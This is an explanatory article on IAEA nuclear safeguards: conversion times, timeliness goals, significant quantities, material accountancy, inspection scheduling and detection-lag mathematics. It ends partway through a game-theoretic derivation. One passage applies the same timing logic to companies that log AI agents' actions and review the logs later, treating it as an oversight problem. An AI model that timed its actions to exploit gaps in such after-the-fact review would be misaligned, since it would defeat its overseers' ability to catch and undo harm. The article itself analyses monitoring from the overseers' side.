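# Timeliness goals in nuclear safeguards and when after-the-fact detection is enough

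## What nuclear safeguards check and why timing matters

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its Statute came into force in 1957. CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* lists 181 member states as of December 2025, about 2,500 employees and a 35-member Board of Governors that meets five times a year.

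Safeguards are the checks that IAEA inspectors make on a country. The country itself is responsible for protecting its nuclear plants against thieves and saboteurs. The inspectors compare what its government has declared with what they find, and they do most of this after the event.

Safeguards began in the early 1950s, when countries that exported reactors and fuel started to write inspection rights into their supply agreements. In the 1960s these countries began to hand inspections over to the IAEA, whose inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway. The IAEA (1983) tells this history in *IAEA Safeguards: Aims, Limitations, Achievements*, a booklet for general readers that is unusually frank about what inspectors cannot do.

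Most safeguards now rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Five parties count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises under Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and agrees under Article III to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. It keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy, so it may hold plutonium or enriched uranium as long as it declares the material and opens it to inspection. In June 2025 the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force.

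### Detection without the power to stop

Inspectors look for diversion, the removal of declared nuclear material from peaceful use, but they cannot stop it if they find it. A government can send police to recover stolen plutonium, whereas the IAEA, according to its 1983 booklet, has "no means of physically preventing" a state from breaking its agreement.

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972; INFCIRC/153), the template for nearly all NPT agreements, sets out the limits. Inspectors may not operate a facility or give orders to its staff, but they can make requests of the operator. The state can object to any inspector the IAEA proposes. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine visit to the more sensitive plants and at least a week's notice elsewhere, although it may make some visits unannounced. Inspectors may measure and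 seal nuclear material that a state is exporting, but they may not delay the shipment.

Inspectors depend on the state even to enter a site. Iran has not let them into the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025, and four Western governments were still pressing for access at an IAEA Board meeting in November 2026, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

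The Board itself can call on a state to remedy a violation, and it must report the violation to all IAEA members and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. It can also cut off IAEA assistance and ask for supplied material back. None of these measures physically halts work in a weapons laboratory. Other governments have to do that, after the IAEA has told them that something is wrong.

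### The objective in the model agreement

Three paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 set out the logic of safeguards. Paragraph 28 defines the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons, to other explosive devices or "for purposes unknown", and deterrence of diversion "by the risk of early detection". Paragraph 29 makes material accountancy the fundamental measure, with containment and surveillance (in practice, mostly seals and cameras) as important complements. Under paragraph 30, the technical conclusion is the amount of material unaccounted for in each accounting area over a given period, along with the accuracy of that figure.

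The phrase "for purposes unknown" means the IAEA only has to show that material has left peaceful use without explanation, not that it was used to make a bomb. Under paragraph 19, the Board may act even without that evidence if the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". A state that keeps inspectors out can therefore face the same measures as one caught diverting material.

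In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) concedes that deterrence is essentially impossible to quantify and assumes only that it grows with the ability to detect. The 1983 booklet adds that detection might not be a meaningful risk to a state that expects no effective sanctions to follow. Early detection therefore has to make diversion look unattractive beforehand and, if a state diverts material anyway, leave other governments time to act.

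INFCIRC/153 gives no figure for "timely" or "significant", so the IAEA had to set both later. According to the booklet, nobody can deduce these figures from physics alone because the choice also involves policy.

### How material accountancy works

Accountancy means taking stock of nuclear material, which is harder than ordinary stocktaking because the material is radioactive and its owner may have a motive to cheat. The process has four steps.

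1. The operator divides the plant into material balance areas, zones for which it can measure whatever enters, leaves or remains. It records every receipt, shipment, loss and gain. The last full stocktaking plus all later changes gives the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. At intervals, the operator measures what is actually present, the physical inventory.
2. The state collects the operator's figures and reports them to the IAEA. Reports of changes are due within 30 days after the end of the month in which the changes occurred or the operator established them. A report on the whole balance is due within 30 days after each physical inventory.
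3. Inspectors examine the operator's records and check them against the state's reports. Then they make measurements of their own. They count and identify items, weigh containers, take radiation readings and send samples to a laboratory. They check a random selection of the material, because checking everything would take too long.
4. The IAEA compares the books with the measured stock. It asks whether measurement error can explain the difference, known as material unaccounted for (MUF), and gives the state its conclusions for each area.

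The third step matters most because the first two produce only the state's own account, and the state is the party that might be diverting material. A government that has removed fuel assemblies (the bundles of rods that go into a reactor) could replace them with dummies and leave its books unchanged. An auditor who read only the books would find nothing wrong.

The reporting rules allow delays even when everyone is honest. If a plant ships material on March 1, the state can report the shipment on April 30, sixty days later, and still meet its deadline. States must report unusual losses without delay, but only once they believe material may be missing, so this requirement is little help if the state itself took the material.

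Full stocktaking happens even less often. In a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, the operator has to stop production and clean out the equipment, and the IAEA noted in 1983 that this often took longer than seven to ten days. Most operators were reluctant to do it more than once or twice a year, but the IAEA insisted that they do it at least once a year.

Seals and cameras cover the gaps between inspections. Once inspectors have measured a container and sealed it, they can rely on that measurement for as long as the seal is intact. In the booklet's example, cameras at a storage pond for spent reactor fuel took pictures at short intervals, and an inspector reviewed the film every two or three months. Together, the measurements, seals and images provide unbroken evidence that the material has not been moved or altered. Safeguards specialists call this continuity of knowledge. The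 IAEA's figures for 2025 include nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

A seal shows whoever checks it next that somebody has opened the door, but it can't stop a determined government from opening it. The film from the storage pond also revealed removals only after the fact, so a removal in the first week of the interval might go unseen until the last week.

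### How much material counts

The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines a significant quantity (SQ) as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded. This amount depends on the material.

| Material | Category | One significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | Direct-use | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | Direct-use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
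| High-enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | Direct-use | 25 kg of contained uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | Indirect-use | 75 kg of contained uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | Indirect-use | 20 tonnes |

Uranium-235 is the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share above the 0.7% found in nature. The significant quantity (SQ) for enriched uranium is defined by its uranium-235 content alone, so the total weight of uranium in one SQ depends on the enrichment level. At 60% enrichment, one SQ is about 42 kg of uranium.

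An SQ is larger than a critical mass, the minimum needed for an explosive chain reaction, because it includes the material a weapon maker would lose in processing. The figures for direct-use material are the same weights as the thresholds in a 1967 United Nations report on the effects of nuclear weapons. The IAEA acknowledged in 1983 that a state using highly sophisticated techniques could need less, but set such cases aside as special. An SQ is best read as a planning figure for a first, fairly simple device. Inspectors can notice losses much smaller than an SQ where the material comes in countable pieces. A fuel assembly from an ordinary power reactor contains at most about half an SQ of plutonium, so a state would need to take at least two, and inspectors counting the assemblies would find even one missing.

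### What kind of material it is

The categories in the table sort material by how much processing it needs before it can be used in a bomb. Direct-use material can go into a weapon without further enrichment or transmutation, the conversion of one element or isotope into another in a reactor. Indirect-use material must go through one of these processes first. A state that diverts low-enriched uranium must still enrich it further, or irradiate it in a reactor and extract the plutonium, and each step gives inspectors another chance to notice.

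The IAEA also divides direct-use material into unirradiated and irradiated material. Plutonium in spent fuel is irradiated. It is mixed with fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, and a weapon maker would have to separate it from them chemically. Pure plutonium oxide is classed as unirradiated and does not require this separation.

The categories therefore serve as a proxy for conversion time, the time needed to turn a given material into metal weapon components. The IAEA's estimates range from about a week for plutonium metal to as much as a year for low-enriched uranium. These estimates inform the timeliness goals, the IAEA's targets for how soon it should detect the diversion of one SQ. The goals are no shorter than the conversion times. For high-enriched uranium, the goal is one month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter, while the estimate for converting its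 oxide is one to three weeks.

### All at once or a little at a time

A state could divert a significant quantity (SQ) of nuclear material all at once (abrupt diversion) or in small amounts that add up to an SQ over an accounting period (protracted diversion). A state that took 160 grams of plutonium a week would have an SQ, 8 kg, in fifty weeks.

An abrupt diversion leaves a gap that inspectors can find by counting items or spotting a broken seal, provided they look soon enough, so the IAEA makes interim inspections between full stocktakings. A protracted diversion may never leave a visible gap. It shows up, if at all, in the material balance, as a difference too large or too persistent for measurement error to explain.

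Short detection times are meant chiefly for abrupt diversion. The 1983 booklet called this the less likely of the two cases, because a state that seized several SQs would know that the next inventory would expose it, and it could instead lawfully leave the NPT at three months' notice. But exposure at the next inventory deters a state only if it would not have its weapon by then, or if it fears the consequences. The booklet also predicted that more countries would become technically able to divert abruptly, and urged the IAEA to strengthen inspection at the plants and stores that would make this possible.

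According to the booklet, quick detection is unnecessary in the protracted case because a slow diverter takes so long to collect one SQ. This holds if the early removals show up in the accounts. If measurement error hides them, the state can finish collecting before anyone knows it has begun, and it is then as close to a weapon as a state that took everything at once.

### When a record read later protects anyone

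In *Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient?*, the American nonproliferation specialists Victor Gilinsky and Henry Sokolski distinguish monitoring from safeguarding. For them, monitoring lets the IAEA learn of a diversion after it has occurred, while safeguarding detects it early enough for outside authorities to step in before anyone has built a bomb. By that standard, they argue, the IAEA would have to admit that it cannot safeguard plants that separate plutonium or enrich uranium, however often it inspects them. The same books, seals and cameras can serve either purpose, depending on how soon somebody reads the evidence and how much time is then left.

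The question of when a complete record protects anyone if it is only read later also applies beyond nuclear material. A company relies on the same kind of protection when it logs every action of its AI agents and has people review the logs afterwards. These agents are systems that run code, send messages or make payments on the company's behalf.

Whether after-the-fact detection is enough depends on three lengths of time. The detection lag (L) is the time between an act and its detection. The response time (R) is the time from detection until someone has effectively stopped or undone the act. The time to irreversible harm (H) is the time from the act until its harm can no longer be prevented or undone. After-the-fact detection is enough only if the response is complete before the harm is irreversible, which means L + R must be less than H. In the nuclear case, inspectors can shorten L, R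 is up to governments, and H depends on the material a state has taken and how much of the weapon it has already built.

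## How conversion times and timeliness goals are set

The IAEA gives figures for two of the three times that determine whether after-the-fact detection is enough. Its conversion times are the closest thing in safeguards to an estimate of H, the time to irreversible harm. Its timeliness goals are targets for L, the detection lag. Neither includes time for governments to respond.

The table lists conversion times alongside timeliness goals. The conversion times are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions of the IAEA's glossary, and the goals come from the 2001 edition.

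| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal | Goal divided by conversion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, high-enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | 3 to 4 |
| The same materials in pure compounds, unirradiated mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | 1.4 to 4 |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | 1 to 3 |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year | 1 to 4 |

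Every timeliness goal is at least as long as the longest estimated conversion time for its material, so inspections scheduled to meet the goal may not catch a diversion before the state has finished converting the material. For irradiated fuel and indirect-use material, the goal equals the longest estimate. For unirradiated direct-use material, the goal is longer than that, and for metal it is three to four times the conversion time, counting a month as 30 days.

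### What the conversion times assume

The IAEA estimates conversion times for a state that has prepared everything except the nuclear material. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary, this state already has every plant it needs for conversion and manufacture, has tested its processes on substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. The conversion time ends when the metal components are finished, and it excludes the time needed to transport the material to the plant, assemble the device or do anything after that.

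Both choices keep the estimates short. A state that still had to build plants would take longer than the table shows, and even a fully prepared state would need some extra time for transport and assembly. The estimates are also rough. The IAEA gives them as an "order of days" or an "order of months", and adds that no single factor determines the range of one to three weeks. Pure compounds tend to take closer to one week, and mixtures and scrap closer to three.

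The assumption about plants matters most in the lower half of the table. A state can convert irradiated fuel in one to three months only if it already has a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, and can run the plant without inspectors noticing. Converting low-enriched uranium likewise requires an enrichment plant or a reactor. The IAEA later relaxed one of its goals because it thought it could rule out hidden plants in some countries.

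In 2001 the IAEA also assumed that the state had planned the diversion carefully to keep the risk of discovery low until it had made at least one device. The best time for such a state to divert material is just after an inspection.

### Where the goals come from

The IAEA asked its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts, to put figures on the "timely detection" that INFCIRC/153 requires. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, SAGSI spent several years turning the agreement's wording into four quantities: how much material has to go missing, how soon inspectors should detect it, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they may raise a false alarm.

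SAGSI sent its estimates to the IAEA's director of safeguards in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and judging how well the IAEA carried them out. It was careful not to call them requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms. So the IAEA does not break any agreement when it misses a timeliness goal, and a state may lawfully hold material that it could convert faster than the goal allows for.

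The goals that the IAEA set in the 1970s on SAGSI's advice were provisional, but they stayed in place for 40 years with a single change, according to James Larrimore's *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*. Larrimore joined the IAEA's safeguards department in 1985 and worked on its inspection rules for many years.

The mismatch for metal arises partly because the IAEA set one goal for each category of material. Unirradiated direct-use material covers the first two rows of the table, so metal has the same one-month goal as powders, solutions and scrap, although a state could convert metal sooner than most of them.

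Suppose inspectors visit a store of plutonium metal every 30 days and would always notice if one significant quantity (SQ) were missing. A state that took the metal the day after a visit could make it into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, about three weeks before the inspectors discovered the loss. If the state took the metal on a random day, the chance that inspectors would arrive before it had finished would be the conversion time divided by the interval between visits. For metal, this is between 23% (7/30) and 33% (10/30).

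The same calculation gives 23% to 70% for pure compounds and mixtures, and 33% to 100% for irradiated fuel inspected every three months. These odds might deter a cautious government, but one that knows the inspection schedule can avoid them. Unannounced inspections reduce that advantage.

The other SAGSI quantities limit what a timely visit can achieve. The IAEA chooses how many items inspectors check to reach a set probability of detection. In 2001 it listed two standard levels, 90% for "high" and 20% for "low". It kept the probability of a false alarm at 5% or less because inspectors have to follow up every apparent loss. At the low level, a monthly visit therefore gives only a 20% chance of detection each month.

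### From goals to inspections

The IAEA put the goals into routine practice through its Safeguards Criteria, rules for what inspectors check at each type of facility, how thoroughly and how often. Jon Jennekens, who became head of safeguards in 1987, wanted inspectors to work to the same standard everywhere. The project to write the Criteria took three years, with Larrimore as technical secretary, and they came into use in 1991.

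Under the Criteria, each facility has an inspection goal with two components. The quantity component covers the activities the IAEA needs to conclude that nobody has diverted one SQ or more over a material balance period (the time between two full stocktakings) and that the operator has not produced or separated direct-use material there without declaring it. The timeliness component covers the periodic activities the IAEA needs to conclude that there has been no abrupt diversion of one SQ or more during the calendar year.

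For the quantity component, inspectors check the operator's full stocktaking, usually once a year. This check, which the IAEA calls a physical inventory verification, is the main defence against protracted diversion. For the timeliness component, inspectors return between stocktakings for interim inventory verifications, which are narrower checks that the material is still there.

The three goals then determine how many visits a facility needs.

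- A store with at least one SQ of separated plutonium needs a check every month, so the yearly inventory and eleven interim inspections.
- A pond with irradiated fuel needs a check every three months, so the yearly inventory and three interim inspections.
- A plant that handles only low-enriched uranium needs one check a year, and the yearly inventory serves for both components.

These are minimum numbers, and inspectors may come more often for other reasons. In 2015, the IAEA made 81 inspections at five enrichment plants, about 16 per plant, in states where it applied a streamlined system called integrated safeguards. Enrichment plants mostly handle low-enriched uranium, which has a one-year goal. But a state could misuse such a plant to make high-enriched uranium, so inspectors need to check how the plant is running as well as its uranium stock.

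INFCIRC/153 also limits the number of visits. If a facility's stock and yearly throughput are both at or below five effective kilograms, inspectors may make only one routine inspection a year. An effective kilogram weights material by its usefulness for weapons, and for plutonium it equals an ordinary kilogram. Five kilograms of plutonium is less than one SQ, so this limit doesn't conflict with the monthly goal. A sealed store may receive up to 50 person-days of inspection a year, enough for two inspectors to spend two days there every month. However, the agreement requires the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards, and a state that finds the visits burdensome can cite that clause.

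#### How often inspectors met the goals

The IAEA used to score itself on both components. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, explains the method in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (2017). A facility fully attained the timeliness component if inspectors carried out all the required checks and resolved any anomalies within the prescribed periods. It partially attained the component if inspectors carried out the checks in more than 70% of the intervals and overran the other time limits by no more than 30%. With a monthly goal, inspectors could therefore miss three months out of twelve and still record partial attainment.

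In 2000 the IAEA had 276 facilities with direct-use material to evaluate. It fully met the timeliness goals at 85% of them, partly met them at 7%, and did not meet them even partly at the remaining 22 or so. It fully met the goals at all 38 conversion and fuel fabrication plants under safeguards, but did not meet them even partly at one of the four reprocessing plants. The average understates how troubling this is, because reprocessing plants produce separated plutonium.

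Cochran wrote in 2005 that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required. The figures for 2000 only partly support this, because the IAEA missed goals at only a minority of facilities. A missed goal is not evidence that a state has diverted anything. The IAEA's staff investigated each failure and asked the state to correct the causes where necessary. In its overall evaluation, the IAEA gave more weight to the quantity component than to timeliness because it considered the yearly balance more important for its conclusions.

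### Longer intervals after a broader conclusion

The IAEA based the Safeguards Criteria on the assumption that it could not rule out a hidden conversion capability in any state, whatever else it knew about that state. It therefore applied the same conversion times and timeliness goals to a country with one research reactor as to a country with a large nuclear industry.

After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA sought ways to look for hidden activities. This led to the additional protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA approved the model text in 1997. When a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement (the NPT type) and an additional protocol in force, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. To do so, it must have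 found no signs of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The IAEA drew this conclusion for seven states in its report for 2000.

The broader conclusion gives the IAEA a reason to inspect material less often if it needs further processing before anyone can use it in a weapon. Bytchkov and Carlson explain the reasoning in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*. If the IAEA has good grounds to believe that a state has no plants that can do this processing, the state would have to build one before it could use diverted material in a weapon. That would take time and give inspectors something else to notice.

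In practice, the IAEA changed only the goal for irradiated direct-use material (mostly spent fuel at reactors), which it lengthened from three months to a year. A comparison in *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*, from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT), shows that the other two goals stayed the same. The difference makes sense because a state that already has separated plutonium doesn't need a reprocessing plant.

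The safety of the one-year goal depends on whether the IAEA would notice a secret reprocessing plant in time. Larrimore reports that the change rested on the assumption that it probably would. Cochran cites two American laboratory studies of how quickly a state could prepare a small plant. The estimates were four to six months from the start of construction in one study and about eight months until the first plutonium in the other. A state could leave its spent fuel untouched while it built the plant, wait for the annual inspection and divert the fuel straight afterwards. It would then have up to a year before the next inspection to complete a conversion that the IAEA expects to take one to three months. That inspection would come too late, so the IAEA would have to detect the plant's construction.

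The broader conclusion cannot guarantee that nothing is hidden because, as Bytchkov and Carlson note, a lack of detected signs does not prove this with certainty. The IAEA renews the conclusion every year, and a state that loses it would presumably go back to the three-month goal. But by then the state would already have benefited from the longer interval.

The boundary between irradiated and unirradiated material is also unclear. Under the longer goals, irradiated material needs a check once a year and unirradiated material once a month, but the IAEA defines irradiated material only as containing "substantial amounts" of fission products, without giving a number. Spent fuel becomes less radioactive as it ages, which makes it easier to handle. DFAT asks whether very old fuel should therefore get more intensive safeguards, and says the move to a one-year goal makes the question more pressing.

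### Targets for individual states

The IAEA has since moved further from uniform rules. In its safeguards report for 2004, it introduced the state-level concept, under which it plans inspections around a country's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole. It explained the concept in more detail in two reports to its Board of Governors, GOV/2013/38 and GOV/2014/41. Since 2014 it has drawn up all its state-level approaches as these reports describe.

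Under the process outlined in the IAEA's 2022 glossary, analysts first identify the routes by which a state could obtain one SQ of weapon-usable metal. They consider only technical plausibility, not the government's intentions. For example, a state might divert spent fuel, secretly reprocess it at a declared plant, and convert the product to metal in a hidden workshop. The IAEA then sets technical objectives for detecting steps along these routes and gives each objective a performance target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a certain period. Planners then choose the inspections and other checks that will meet these targets.

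The IAEA also considers six state-specific factors, including the state's technical capabilities, the quality of its accounting system and how well it has cooperated. This removes the main weakness of the old premise, which treated all states alike. It also makes the IAEA's judgement more important, because analysts who underestimate a state's capabilities will allow too much time.

DFAT favoured this kind of flexibility. In its paper, it proposed letting the IAEA inspect more or less often than the standard goals require, depending on the IAEA's confidence that a state has no hidden activities, how quickly it would probably detect them, and the cost. DFAT also wanted guidelines for these decisions, so that other countries could see how the IAEA had reached them.

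For declared material, the IAEA can start from a conversion time and work out how often to check, but undeclared activities, such as hidden plants, have no declared stock to count and no agreed time limit. Larrimore reports that the shift to looking for such activities raised hard questions about how often the IAEA should evaluate the evidence, and whether it had a legal basis for setting time limits that governments would support.

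#### A changed definition of detection time

The wording of the two glossaries reflects the change. In 2001 the IAEA defined detection time as "the maximum time that may elapse" between a diversion and its detection. It added that, for a state without the broader conclusion, this time should correspond approximately to the conversion time. Readers could therefore see that the one-month goal did not match the conversion time of 7 to 10 days for metal.

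In 2022 the IAEA defined detection time as an estimate of "the time available for detection" of a step on a route to a weapon, and dropped the sentence about matching conversion times. Detection time was previously a limit for inspectors, but it now describes how long the state would need and is one of several inputs planners use to decide how often to inspect. The IAEA still says it uses conversion times to work out timely detection requirements under the Safeguards Criteria, which, according to Larrimore, remain in use for some states.

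The new definition also covers routes that involve undeclared production. But a route ends when the state has one SQ of metal suitable for a weapon. If inspectors used all of the available time, they would raise the alarm just as the metal was ready, leaving no time to respond.

The three goals are also harder to find in the 2022 edition. The 2001 edition gave all three values in a separate entry in the section on safeguards concepts. That section no longer has such an entry, and under "timeliness" the index lists only the timeliness component of the inspection goal. The entry on inspection frequency still refers to "timeliness detection goals" but gives no values. The IAEA has not abandoned the goals, though, since its 2025 letter to Iran still gave a goal of one month for high-enriched uranium.

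Outsiders can now see less of both the targets and the results. The IAEA treats each state-level approach as an internal document. Heinonen found that its annual implementation report for 2010 no longer distinguished between the quantity and timeliness components, and that the report for 2015 gave no figures for goal attainment. He adds that the IAEA's guidelines for integrated safeguards still require inspectors to meet minimum goals for both. Without the figures, though, outsiders can't tell from the reports whether performance got worse.

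### The dispute over the numbers

Cochran accepts most of the IAEA's conversion times, at least at the lower ends of their ranges. His main complaint is that the timeliness goals don't follow from them.

He checks the estimate for metal against the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945. He calculates that the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge had not produced enough uranium for the bomb before July 14. Shipments to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos took about two days, and the last finished components left by air on July 26. Los Alamos must therefore have made the last of them in nine days or less, which fits the IAEA's range of 7 to 10 days.

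This is a single case, and Cochran had to infer the date from production figures. Los Alamos had also received uranium in batches for about a year, so its staff had practice. But the IAEA assumes a state that has tested its processes and has everything else ready, and Los Alamos in July 1945 fits that description well. The case shows that a well-prepared laboratory could work this fast with 1940s technology, but it is little help in estimating how long an unprepared state would need.

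Cochran accepts one week for pure compounds and mixtures but considers three weeks too generous. He accepts one to three months for irradiated fuel, except in a state that runs a reprocessing plant. Such a state could divert plutonium after separating it, so he would apply the shorter times for compounds there. For low-enriched uranium, he accepts three months but finds twelve too long. He thinks a state with a hidden enrichment plant, or one that converted a declared plant to make high-enriched uranium, might need only weeks.

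Cochran would set every goal at the lower end of the conversion range. With the IAEA's figures, the goals would be about a week for unirradiated direct-use material, a month for irradiated fuel and three months for indirect-use material, each a third or a quarter of its present length.

Cochran also considers the SQ values too high. In earlier work for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, he and colleagues proposed cutting the values for plutonium and high-enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. Lower values would also affect timing, because more facilities would hold at least one SQ and so need interim inspections. Inspectors would also have to detect much smaller losses. Cochran adds that the conversion times might change if a weapon maker had less material to process.

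#### The case for the existing goals

Defenders of the goals can point out that the conversion times describe a worst case. Most states have made none of the preparations that the IAEA assumes, and would probably need much longer than a month to make a weapon. Even a prepared state would need some extra time for transport and assembly.

This argument is weaker for a government that prepares before it diverts plutonium. Any government planning a diversion has good reason to do so, and the IAEA chose its assumptions with such a government in mind. For inspectors meeting a one-month goal to detect the diversion before that government had a weapon made from diverted metal, transport and assembly would have to take about three weeks. In 1945 the uranium reached Los Alamos in two days. The argument is stronger for irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, where the goals match the upper ends of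 the ranges and a diverter without hidden plants would need much longer.

Some former officials describe a stricter standard than the IAEA applied. One of Bytchkov and Carlson's criteria for good performance is that the interval between timely-detection inspections must not exceed the conversion time for the category of material. If the limit is the top of each conversion-time range, the goals for irradiated fuel and indirect-use material meet this criterion. The one-month goal for unirradiated direct-use material is too long, by about nine days for compounds and mixtures and by more for metal. Civil nuclear programmes do not normally produce weapons-grade metal, so compounds such as plutonium oxide, which fuel plants and reprocessing plants handle routinely, are a more practical concern.

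A second defence is that shorter goals would require many more inspections. In 2000 the IAEA evaluated 58 facilities with unirradiated direct-use material. Weekly visits to all of them would mean about 3,000 inspections a year, compared with about 700 for monthly visits. In 2003 the IAEA made 2,363 inspections worldwide. Cameras and remote monitoring could replace some of the visits, but Cochran's goals would still require a much larger inspectorate or a different way of working. Larrimore recalls that states with large nuclear programmes already felt they had too many inspections, and member states kept pressing the IAEA to become more efficient.

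Others question whether quick detection is the main purpose of safeguards. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, reported that many member states had begun to emphasize assurance that no diversion had taken place more than deterrence through early detection. Jennekens, then head of IAEA safeguards, and Lovett found that opinions varied widely on what "timely" meant, how timely safeguards needed to be, and whether the IAEA should put more effort into detecting diversions sooner or into detecting smaller ones.

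The existing goals are easier to defend if the purpose of safeguards is assurance. Honest states want the IAEA to confirm each year that their material is where it should be, and a thorough yearly inventory does this better than a quick monthly check. Bytchkov and Carlson similarly describe safeguards as essentially a verification system, in which the IAEA looks for signs that a state has broken its undertakings and, if it finds none, concludes that the state has kept them.

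But neighbours rely on that assurance because they fear what a dishonest state might do, so a correct report that arrives after the weapon is finished has little value to them. INFCIRC/153 also names timely detection and deterrence as the objective, so the IAEA cannot simply replace them with assurance. Larrimore, who spent years writing and revising the inspection rules, thinks the principal goal should be early warning to the Board, so that governments have time to act.

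Cochran himself doubts that shorter goals would be enough, because he thinks even 7 to 10 days is far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from finishing a weapon. He would therefore bar states without nuclear weapons from holding one SQ or more of unirradiated direct-use material, and from running enrichment plants or any reprocessing plant of pilot scale or larger.

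## How long a diversion can stay hidden

The timeliness goals determine how often inspectors visit. The detection lag (L) is the time until inspectors arrive, plus the time they take to measure the material and compare the results with the books, plus, if the two disagree, the time the IAEA takes to find out why. The cause may be a diversion, a weighing error, or powder stuck inside a machine.

A diversion can stay hidden for longer than the interval between inspections, because the IAEA may still need time for measurements and explanations after inspectors arrive. If they come once a month, the wait for them alone can use up the one-month detection goal for plutonium oxide, and any further time makes detection late.

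Measuring takes longest at plants that handle powders and liquids. In *Falling Behind*, a volume edited by Sokolski (2008), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, estimates that a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week. If the plant takes stock once a year and the state has 30 days to report the result, plutonium that disappears the day after a stocktaking may not show up in the state's report for about 400 days.

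Explaining a discrepancy can take longer still. In 2002 European inspectors found an unacceptable gap in the plutonium accounts of a fuel plant at Cadarache in France. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that the inspectors had accepted the operator's explanation only by September 2004.

### When inspectors can miss a diversion

Suppose inspectors come every T days, and each visit has a probability p of revealing the diversion. If the state starts just after a visit, inspectors catch it after T days with probability p, after 2T days with probability (1 − p)p, and so on. The average lag is

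L = T × [p + 2(1 − p)p + 3(1 − p)²p + …] = T/p

With monthly visits, a diversion stays hidden for an average of 33 days at the IAEA's 2001 "high" detection level (90%) and 150 days at its "low" level (20%). These averages assume that the diversion starts just after a visit. If it starts on a random day, both are 15 days shorter, because the next visit is on average half a month away.

Some diversions stay hidden much longer than the average. If each monthly visit has a 20% chance of detecting a diversion, the chance that it goes undetected is 51% after three visits and 7% after twelve. Even if the twelfth visit is a yearly stocktaking that never misses anything, the average time to detection falls only from 150 to 140 days.

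When p is low, better inspections help more than more frequent ones. At a 20% detection probability, visiting every 15 days would cut the average lag from 150 to 75 days. Raising the probability to 90% instead would cut the lag to 33 days with no extra visits, although each visit would take more work.

The formula assumes that each visit has an independent chance of detecting the diversion. This is reasonable if inspectors pick a new random sample of containers each time, but too optimistic if the state has found a trick that keeps working. The IAEA's 2001 glossary lists several such tricks, including replacing diverted fuel with dummies and borrowing material from another plant while inspectors are present. A dummy that passes an instrument check on one visit will probably pass the same check on the next.

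### Choosing the date of an inspection

Random inspection dates make it harder for a state to time a diversion. Analysts can use game theory, the mathematics of decisions by parties who anticipate each other, to estimate how much this helps.

Suppose a stocktaking at the end of each year always reveals a diversion from a store of nuclear material, and inspectors can make one extra visit during the year. If they always visit at mid-year, a state that starts diverting material on January 1 or just after the visit has six months before the next check. Any other fixed date leaves a gap of more than six months.

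Now suppose the inspector draws the date at random and the state cannot see the inspection take place. The diversion starts at time s and the inspection takes place at time t, both measured in years. If the diversion starts before the inspection, the lag is t − s. If it starts afterwards, the lag runs to the end of the year and is 1 − s. The inspector draws t from a probability density q(t) between 0 and some last date b.

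1. The inspector wants every start date to give the state the same average lag, so that the state gains nothing by choosing cleverly. When s moves slightly later, the average lag changes at the rate (1 − s)q(s) − 1. Setting this to zero gives q(s) = 1/(1 − s). The density rises through the year. By waiting a day the state loses a day, but it gains if the inspection falls on that day, because it then has the rest of the year. As the rest of the year shrinks, the chance of an inspection has to grow to keep the two in balance.
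2. The probabilities must add up to 1. The integral of 1/(1 − t) from 0 to b is −ln(1 − b), so b = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The last possible inspection date is around August 19.
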